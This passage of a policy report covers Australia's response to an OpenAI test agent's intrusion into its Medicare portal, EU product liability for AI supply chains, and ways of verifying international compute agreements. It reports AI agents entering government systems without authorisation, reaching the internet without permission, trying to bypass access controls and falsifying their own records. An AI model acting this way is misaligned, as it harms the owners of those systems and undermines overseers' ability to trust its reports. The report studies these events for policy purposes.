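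Accounts also differ on what OpenAI's agents did on the websites of three other public bodies: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Marles said that the agent had behaved there as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). But OpenAI later said that its agents had tried and failed to get around access controls at the institute, and that it was unsure whether Victoria had meant to make some of the retrieved material accessible.

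The government could settle some of these points by publishing its own findings. Williams (2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government commissioned a rapid review in September but has released only the recommendations, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

### The hearing in Sydney

Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026), more than a month before the public heard of the incident. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that the committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear after Albanese's announcement. Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

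Kwon opened by apologising on 6 October and called the company's response "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported. He said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts to tell. He said that in future OpenAI would notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the June break-in without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

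Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that the previous week it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports this as an improvement, and it is. But the alert also means that an OpenAI agent had got into another Australian system, either after the company apologised for the first hack or only days before the apology.

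Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had searched its transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government sites, a claim the committee had no way to check.

An Australian parliamentary committee can summon people and documents within the country. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine, capped at A$25,000 for a company. But a summons has little practical force against someone in San Francisco. The committee could have pursued any staff or subsidiary OpenAI had in Australia, but they might have known little about an internal test in the United States. Kwon's evidence was useful, but the committee got it because OpenAI wanted to repair its relations with Australia.

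### Intent, privacy and the duty to tell

In September, Albanese predicted "legal consequences" for the break-in. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said one relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed it, and thought such offences were a poor fit for AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot hold intent or knowledge.

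Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's location would not by itself prevent a charge, since the Code's computer offences cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. But intent and knowledge would be difficult to prove, because no employee seems to have known about the break-in until August.

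The Code lets a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company that permitted an offence, even tacitly, and a prosecutor can try to prove permission by showing that the company's culture tolerated lawbreaking. OpenAI staff had seen other agents reach the internet without permission in late May, which might help such a case. But knowing that agents sometimes break rules is not the same as knowing that one is entering an Australian server, and unlike those agents, the Medicare agent was meant to use the internet.

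Nobody has tested these arguments. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That reason is strange, because the prime minister had described the break-in to the international press. HeadTopics also writes that the agent broke no current law, but no court or official has found this. When a reporter asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

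Australia's Privacy Act almost certainly covers OpenAI, because it applies to foreign companies that carry on business in the country and OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Australians. But the Act protects only personal information, and totals for medical spending do not normally identify anyone.

The Act's rules on data breaches would have done little to speed up OpenAI's email, even if the agent had opened patients' records. They require an organisation that holds personal information to notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the records, and it did not know about the intrusion. Australia's rules on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure also apply to the operators of the systems. No Australian statute seems to have required the developer of the intruding agent to tell anyone, so OpenAI's delay fell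 short of good conduct but did not break a legal deadline.

### What Australia could order

| What Australia might want | Who controls it | How Australia could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A safer portal | Services Australia | Its own decision; the minister asked it to move the data to a newer platform |
| Records of visits to the portal | Services Australia | Its own forensic investigation |
| The agent's logs and reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI's consent, or a legal demand in the United States |
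| The model, for testing | OpenAI | OpenAI's consent |
| Altman's testimony | Altman | His consent, unless he came to Australia |
| A halt to similar tests | OpenAI | OpenAI's consent, or action by the US government |

The portal's records might show which files someone opened, but not why the agent opened them or what else it did that day. Investigators needed OpenAI's logs to learn that, and they needed the model itself to find out whether it would do the same thing again.

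OpenAI cooperated with Services Australia, offering a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. But it chose what to hand over, and the mistake about credentials shows why an investigator would want to see the original records.

Australia can ask the US Justice Department for help under a legal assistance treaty, but only in a criminal matter, and the police had not opened one. A newer agreement, in force since 2024, lets Australian authorities demand data directly from American online service providers. It covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum under section 478.1 is two years. The Code's computer offences with longer sentences require something more, such as damage to data, which nobody has reported here.

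So Australia, whose system was damaged, had neither the logs nor the model. The United States could compel OpenAI to produce both, but it was not the victim in this case, and its officials had no duty to act on Australia's behalf. They did have their own reasons to look at OpenAI, because AI agents had also entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. An American inquiry into those cases might uncover evidence about the Medicare portal, but Australia would still depend on Washington to share it.

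Australia also could not see how common such break-ins were. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, each about its own case. Albanese spoke of dozens of incidents after he returned from New York, but he had not known about the others when he announced the Medicare one. Only OpenAI could see the pattern, and a government that knows of one break-in may reasonably treat it as an accident when it is one of many.

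### The planned law

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models, and security controls at every stage of development.

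The recommendation asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. Albanese went further than the recommendation and promised that national standards would require proper notification. The reporting deadline is still unclear.

If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare incident within 72 hours of discovering it on 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day limit, it would have known two weeks earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident. The proposed duty to keep security controls throughout development could shorten such delays if it required the kind of live monitoring that Kwon described.

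The review also recommends exploring protections for developers that report incidents and near misses promptly. Without them, the threat of a penalty could discourage developers from searching their own records, as possible EU fines could. But a broad protection would let a careless developer avoid punishment by reporting quickly. Australia could limit the protection to the report itself, so that a regulator could still punish poor controls if it proved them with other evidence, although the developer would also hold much of that evidence.

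According to Williams, the new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. This is roughly the European approach of making access a condition of doing business. It should give OpenAI some reason to comply, since the company wants Australian customers. But Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, and a developer might withhold a product rather than open an unreleased model to inspectors. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could do the tests.

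Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubts that any fine could be large enough and wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable. The review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in or knew about it. A court would still have to decide whether reading some spending statistics counts as harm. Albanese avoided a question about whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

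Much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under Australia's 2024 offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, the company must show that it had adequate procedures. If the AI offence worked the same way, OpenAI would have to produce its test records in an Australian court to defend itself. If the prosecutor had to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, the case would again depend on documents in California.

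## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays along the supply chain

A conviction under Australia's planned offence would punish a developer but would not by itself compensate anyone its AI system had injured. Victims usually have to bring a civil claim for that, and the EU has rewritten the rules for one kind of claim in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers call this strict, or no-fault, liability.

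The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, also imposed strict liability but left doubt about whether software was a product. The new directive covers software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, but that information is not a product.

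It may be hard to tell information from software when a chatbot gives bad advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product-liability claim over an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court would probably treat a tool sold for checking prescriptions as a product, because checking them is the software's function, but a general chatbot that makes a mistake in checking a prescription is a harder case.

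### The start date and the national laws

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Its first published text covered only products released "after 9 December", and the 1985 rules continue only for products marketed before that date. Neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

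The two regimes will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). AI products may come under the new regime sooner than most. Under the recitals, a system that is substantially modified by an update or by its own continuous learning counts as reaching the market when the modification occurs. A tool that a clinic bought in 2025 could therefore come under the new law if its maker replaces the underlying model.

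Each government must write the Directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Portugal and Spain, had made no publicly known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government had published no draft by 4 December but still expected to meet the deadline.

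If a country is late putting the Directive into national law, a patient there generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient might be able to sue the government for losses caused by the delay. A patient injured by WardNote in Portugal could be in this position.

### One patient and several defendants

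Suppose a clinic in Germany uses a tool that checks prescriptions. A Dutch firm makes the tool and runs it on an American developer's model, which a contractor in Vietnam fine-tuned for the Dutch firm. The tool misses a dangerous combination of a blood thinner and an antifungal drug. A doctor prescribes both, and the patient has a serious bleed that costs €200,000 in treatment and lost income.

| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Likely defence |
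|---|---|---|
| Dutch firm | It made the tool, and it answers for defective components that it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Vietnamese contractor | It made a component, the adapted model | The defect came from the firm's instructions or the original model |
| American developer | It made a component, the original model, if that model was defective and made the tool defective | The defect came from the fine-tuning or the tool's design |
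| The developer's EU representative | It answers for a manufacturer outside the EU | The developer's own defences |
| Clinic | National law on medical negligence, since merely using the tool does not make it a manufacturer | The staff took reasonable care |

The Dutch firm is the easiest company for the patient to sue because it is in the EU and the patient doesn't have to find out which company introduced the fault. The other claims matter mostly if the Dutch firm cannot pay.

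Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on one's own data could make a company liable as a manufacturer. Unless product-safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker had not foreseen, and also changes or increases the danger. This test does not depend on the amount of compute used, so a fine-tune far too small to create duties under the AI Act could still create liability under the Directive.

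Many foreign developers must already appoint a representative under the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer, which seems to include those appointed under the AI Act. A company that agreed to keep documents could therefore owe damages for a model it has never run, and might be unable to pay them. In a non-binding resolution, the German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for representatives.

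In the WardNote example, the maker is in India, so an importer or representative matters much more. If neither exists in the EU, liability passes to a "fulfilment service provider", a company that handles at least two of the tasks of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching a product. Software delivered over the internet needs none of these tasks. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name an EU company responsible for the product, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. EU rules on medical devices normally require a foreign manufacturer to have a representative, which should help WardNote's patients, but buyers of less regulated software may find nobody to claim against.

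### What the patient must prove

The patient must prove the damage, the defect, and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as a prescription checker's is, the court must take into account any failure to do so. A notice that the tool "may make mistakes" would not be enough to excuse it.

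Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This partly solves the problem Australia had with OpenAI's records. A developer that withholds test logs held in California makes its own case harder to win, so a German court doesn't need to seize them.

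But this works against the American developer only if the patient sues it. The Dutch firm can disclose only what it has, which may not include the training records. Germany's law therefore also lets courts order third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence. A third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal creates no presumption of a defect. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted at a hearing that Germany had the power to extend disclosure this way. The Directive's recitals support the extension, since they list disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate.

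Courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed, so patients can't use them this way yet and will have to rely on medical-device rules for now.

Even with the records, a patient may be unable to explain why a model missed a warning. If proof is excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows they are likely. Suppose 2% of comparable patients bleed on the blood thinner alone, and 5% when they take both drugs. The combination accounts for about 60% of bleeds among patients who take both. If doctors would have followed the warning 80% of the time, the chance that it would have prevented this bleed is 48%. A court that normally requires a high degree of probability would reject the claim. Under the presumption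 the patient might win, but the Directive does not specify how probable "likely" is. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so the same evidence could succeed in one country and fail in another.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Developers will probably use this defence often, because no test finds every fault in a model. The defence weakens over time because the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. If researchers publish a fault and a manufacturer leaves it in place, it can hardly claim that nobody could have found it. Germany keeps the defence for most products, while Finland excludes it.

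### How the defendants divide the bill

If several companies are liable, the patient can collect the full €200,000 from any of them. A company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Suppose the Dutch firm pays, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the contractor, 20% to the American developer and 30% to the firm. The firm can claim €100,000 from the contractor and €40,000 from the developer. If it recovers nothing from either, it bears the whole cost.

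The firm may also have given up its claim in advance. The Directive recognises contracts in which a manufacturer agrees not to seek contributions from a small software supplier. It is less clear whether a large developer could get the same protection through its terms of service. But no contract or national ceiling can reduce what the patient receives.

This gives the Dutch firm a reason, before it buys access to the model, to ask the developer for its test results and a promise to share any damages. Reed Smith advises companies to review their supply contracts for reasons like this. Liability could therefore spread safety information further along the supply chain, though a small firm has little power to negotiate with a leading developer.

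### Open-source models

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Dutch firm had used a model published by volunteers, the firm, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects.

A company that publishes weights may not qualify for the directive's exemption for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity, and under the recitals, software exchanged for personal data usually counts as commercial. DeepSeek also sells access to its open models, so an injured patient could argue that the free release promotes the paid service. DeepSeek could reply that the recitals say putting open-source software in a public repository does not by itself place it on the market. No court has yet decided such a case under the new law.

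### Harms outside the Directive

Only natural persons can receive compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner uses it for work.

Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create liability under the Directive on their own. If Grok undressed a woman in an image, she would have a claim only if the image caused a recognised psychological injury, though data-protection law might help her separately. Businesses that lost access to Fable 5 would have no claim. A company whose systems an agent has entered, like Hugging Face, would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

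The Directive might not make a company liable for harm caused by an AI agent it was only testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. Suppose such an agent broke into a hospital's systems through a flaw in the hospital's software, and a patient was hurt. If the flaw made the software defective, its maker would owe the patient full compensation, even though the intruder contributed to the harm. The software maker would then have to use national law to recover any of that money from the company that ran the agent.

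The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the companies by easing fault-based claims from businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A company attacked by an AI agent still has to prove carelessness under national rules, often from records that the developer holds.

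### Collecting money abroad

A German judgment against the Dutch firm is fairly easy to enforce, since EU countries generally enforce one another's civil judgments. The United States has no general treaty with the EU on enforcing judgments, so the patient would have to bring a second case there, asking a state court to recognise the German one. These courts often agree if the foreign court had jurisdiction and treated the defendant fairly. Collecting from the Vietnamese contractor would depend on Vietnamese law.

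The German government's reason for making importers and representatives liable too was that foreign manufacturers are hard to pursue, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A large developer with offices or bank accounts in Europe has assets a court can seize, but a contractor or open-weight developer may have none there.

If no liable party can pay, the Directive allows a country to compensate victims from a fund, preferably without public money. Germany's parliament has asked the government to examine a privately financed fund. The German consumer federation suggests modelling it on the country's travel guarantee fund, which protects holidaymakers when a tour operator fails.

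### Why harm crosses borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent and severe. A fault in a base model can spread to products in many sectors and countries at once and hurt people far from where it arose. Retraining can change a system after its release, and harmful output from a country with weak oversight can enter the training data of models elsewhere. Cloud computing also crosses borders, but Tran considers responsibility easier to trace there because customers deal with an identifiable provider.

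The argument about shared faults is convincing, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how often such harm occurs. Tran also concludes that liability systems confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate. The German example suggests that this depends on whether the injured person can sue a solvent company. Although work in three countries went into the faulty tool, the patient could recover full compensation in Europe because a solvent Dutch firm had sold it. A patient whose country has neither such a law nor a local seller would fare much worse.

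### Compensation schemes from other fields

Tran looks for alternatives in fields that already deal with large or international risks:

| Model | How it works | What AI could borrow | Main problem for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine schemes | A common fund pays without proof of fault | Quick payments where courts are weak | An AI system's part in an injury is often unclear |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | States act together in a financial crisis | A fast joint response | The IMF lends to governments and does not compensate victims |
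| US Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Reactor operators insure themselves, with government cover above that | Compulsory insurance with public support | The public may pay for private risks |
| Paris Convention on nuclear liability, 1960 | Layers of at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states together | One party to claim from, usually in one country's courts | AI has no obvious equivalent of the operator |

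The nuclear rules "channel" liability to the operator, who pays even if a supplier caused the accident. For AI, making the firm that sells the final product pay would be simple for victims, but could bankrupt a small company over a fault in someone else's model. The model's developer would have more money, but if liability were channelled to it, it would have to pay for a badly designed medical tool it had never seen. Germany and Austria objected to channelling when governments drafted the Paris Convention, partly because it lets negligent suppliers escape liability. Channelling seems better suited to disasters that start in the model itself than to ordinary product faults.

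Private insurers such as Lloyd's have begun to offer cover for AI risks, but a fault in a widely used model could hit many of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. It expects to pay €10 million a year, and if the clinics' risks are independent, it will very rarely pay more than €20 million. If all the clinics use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still €10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance a year of owing €1 billion.

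A government could cover losses above what insurers can bear. Tran objects that taxpayers would then carry the losses while developers kept the profits, and that developers might take more risks. The case for public money is stronger if the government runs the system or helped to develop it. A levy on developers would avoid much of Tran's objection, but countries would have to agree on who owes it. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement difficult.

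### How much care liability encourages

Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. If a €50,000 test would prevent one injury like the German patient's, the Dutch firm saves money by running it. The incentive works best when the injury is serious and the injured person can identify the company and prove that it caused the harm.

A company's wealth limits how much incentive liability gives it to prevent very large harm. Suppose a developer worth €20 billion has a 1% chance a year of causing €200 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing €300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent €1 billion of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose only what it has, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by just €100 million a year, and liability alone would not make the safeguard worth buying. It would be worthwhile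 for the developer and its insurers only if they could together pay at least €60 billion in damages. The Paris Convention's three layers add up to €1.5 billion. If the harm were a large loss of life, no payment could undo it.

When many people each lose a little, few of them sue. If a faulty AI assistant destroyed family photographs on two million home computers and each owner lost €40, the losses would total €80 million. If only 1% of the owners claimed, the company would pay €800,000. The Directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026), and EU countries must now provide for collective actions on behalf of consumers. These changes make small claims more practical, though someone still has to organise them.

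Some harm shows up only in statistics. Suppose a prescription tool raises the rate of serious bleeds from 2% to 2.2% among 100,000 patients. It has caused about 200 additional bleeds, but each of the 2,200 people who bled has only a 9% chance of being one of those cases. None of them could show that the tool probably caused their injury, so the company might pay nothing. An industry-financed fund could pay each of them 9% of their losses, so that the industry would pay roughly the total losses the tool caused. The fund would need reliable injury records to calculate that share. To reward safer tools, it would also have to base each company's contribution on its own tool's record.

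## Verification proposals: periodic inspection or continuous checking

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns. For dangers of that size, governments may prefer to require precautions and check that developers take them. Two rival states would need similar checks before either limited its own AI companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for such checks, quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

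A verifier has to establish that a claim is precise enough to check, that it is true now, and that it will remain true. The claim "Our models are safe" is too vague to check. "Outsiders tested this model in March" is precise and may be true, but the test does not cover any changes the developer made in April.

### Turning a commitment into checkable claims

Suppose two states each promise that no developer on their territory will train a model using more than 10^26 operations without outside testing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training itself.

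Even the milder promise has loopholes. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop for a month, add another 6 × 10^25 and call it two runs. It could also invite testers only after its own staff had used the model for half a year. A usable version would count all training that builds on the same weights as one run and specify when testing must take place.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not yet been through peer review, separate the computing that a developer declares from the computing it does not. Applied to this promise, their framework gives four claims:

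- The developer's record of each declared run is accurate, including the code, the data and the number of operations.
- Outsiders tested every model above the limit, and the results are genuine.
- The declared work accounts for everything that the known data centres did.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could carry out such a run.

Verification also has to show that the system an inspector tested is the one people are using. Audrey Tang, who worked on Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that no outsider can currently confirm this, or confirm that the test transcript is complete (Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*).

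Current law requires very little verification. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU AI Act relies on developers' own compute figures, as did the American reporting order that Trump revoked.

### How often a visit would catch a breach

Suppose inspectors arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and a breach lasts d days. The chance that no visit falls within the breach is exp(−λd/365), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − exp(−λd/365).

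| Length of breach | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 12% | 33% | 82% |
| 30 days | 28% | 63% | 99% |
| 90 days | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The top row matters because 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

Inspectors may also miss a breach that is under way when they visit. If they notice it only half the time, the effective rate of visits halves. For a 30-day breach, the chance of catching it falls from 28% to 15% with four visits a year, and from 99% to 88% with fifty-two. If the developer knows the dates in advance, it can schedule the run between visits, and the chance of catching it may be close to zero.

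Inspectors can find a breach after it has ended if the data centre keeps a log for a year that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. There would then be about a 98% chance that at least one of four random visits a year falls during a 12-day breach or in the year after it. The log would need protection from the models as well as the company, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records.

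But with four visits a year, the next one is three months away on average. By then the developer would have the finished model and might have published its weights. Periodic inspection with reliable records therefore seems good enough for breaches that a government can punish or correct later. Continuous checking is worth its extra cost when a breach produces something nobody can take back.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

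On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on how China and the United States might check each other's commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn goals into concrete claims and name three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research, testing and talks with public authorities and companies.

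In the ordinary sense of the term, oversight relies on people with access, such as inspectors, auditors and evaluators. It needs no new technology, and an experienced inspector can investigate something odd that nobody had listed in advance. But it depends on what the host lets these people see, and they will remember any trade secrets they learn.

Proof relies on evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the developer. For a training run, it might work like this:

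1. Before training, the developer hands over a fingerprint of its code and data. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the contents.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and fingerprints each copy.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some intervals at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the training from one copy to the next.
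4. If the results match, the record is probably honest.

If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, a verifier who repeated 300 of them would have a 95% chance of including a false one. However, large computations rarely repeat exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. The method also covers only the runs the developer has declared.

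A newer idea is to avoid showing the code and data even to a trusted computer. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is right in principle, but Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, so it is a poor basis for an agreement that governments want soon.

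Infrastructure-based checks would rely on equipment in or around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, for example, proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out whether the recording matches the declared work.

Each approach covers a gap in the others. A proof about one run does not show whether the developer carried out a second. But a power meter may show that the data centre was busy after the declared work had finished, and an inspector can then ask why.

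### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six "layers", or ways to gather evidence. The entries in the table's column on secrets are derived from what each method observes.

| Layer | What it observes | Secrets at risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A log of the chip's own activity | Code, data and weights, unless the analysis is confidential | Some features are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
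| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Parts of the model and its training data | Might fit existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | How busy the data centre is; repeating the work exposes much more | Might fit existing data centres, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Whatever staff disclose | Ready to start; effectiveness unclear |
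| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Research plans and methods | Few technical obstacles; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, hacking and intercepted messages reveal | Potentially anything, without the owner's consent | Established, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would compensate for one another's errors. If three layers each missed a breach half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the failures could be linked, for example if a supplier secretly working for one government tampered with chips, taps and sensors at once.

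The sensors are meant to help the verifier account for a data centre's computation. The verifier estimates how many operations the data centre could have performed, subtracts the declared work, and checks whether any operations are left over. The hundred thousand chips from the earlier example could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a month. A 5% error in the estimate would leave room for 1.3 × 10^25 hidden operations a month, enough for a forbidden run in about eight months. The largest sites need the most accurate measurement, because with the same percentage error, a data centre a tenth of the size would need more than six years to hide such a run.

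Whistleblower programmes work best against schemes that involve many people. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has a 1% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report within a year is 87%. If 20 people know, it is 18%, and a government that threatens its engineers' families could reduce it further. As AI takes over more of the work of training AI, fewer people may need to know.

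### What hardware can measure now

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The most ready one uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as which chips a customer rented and for how long. These records show the scale of a customer's work but not its content. They do not cover a developer that owns its data centre, or show the total that one customer rents from several providers.

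Software can also distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. When training runs are rare, however, even that accuracy can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs a month and ten are training runs, a classifier that errs 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about fifty harmless jobs. Classifiers are also less accurate when a developer spreads training across providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

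Power meters reveal little sensitive information, and every large data centre has them. But a power reading cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Ansari finds no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

A counter inside the chip would measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so they would be weak evidence against an owner who wanted to cheat. A stronger design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for enough chips to have them. Work that started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. He warns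 that chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few firms by then, which would make it harder to get the counters into every chip.

He also argues for using devices that show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspection, rather than waiting for one that nobody can break. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to look closer. This seems sensible for a state that wants to stay in the agreement, but it offers less protection against one that plans to break the seal, finish its run in two weeks and negotiate afterwards.

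### Checks while a model is in use

A limit on training also does not cover what developers do with a model after training. *Beyond Training* describes how a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. An ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. The second model would be far below the limit in the example. No existing compute threshold counts the operations a model performs in use.

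The obvious answer is to check models while they are being used, which is called inference. An operator might have to prove which model is running, keep records of what agents do, or show that a data centre is only serving customers. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says verifiers should be able to test, for example, whether certain computing power is "only being used for inference and not training".

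*Beyond Training* rates 20 such checks. Fifteen build on technology that cloud and AI companies already use commercially, so they are much closer to use than sealed counters. But they suit an operator that cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, which is the case a treaty would have to cover. Checking individual requests can also reveal what users ask.

### Embedded evaluators

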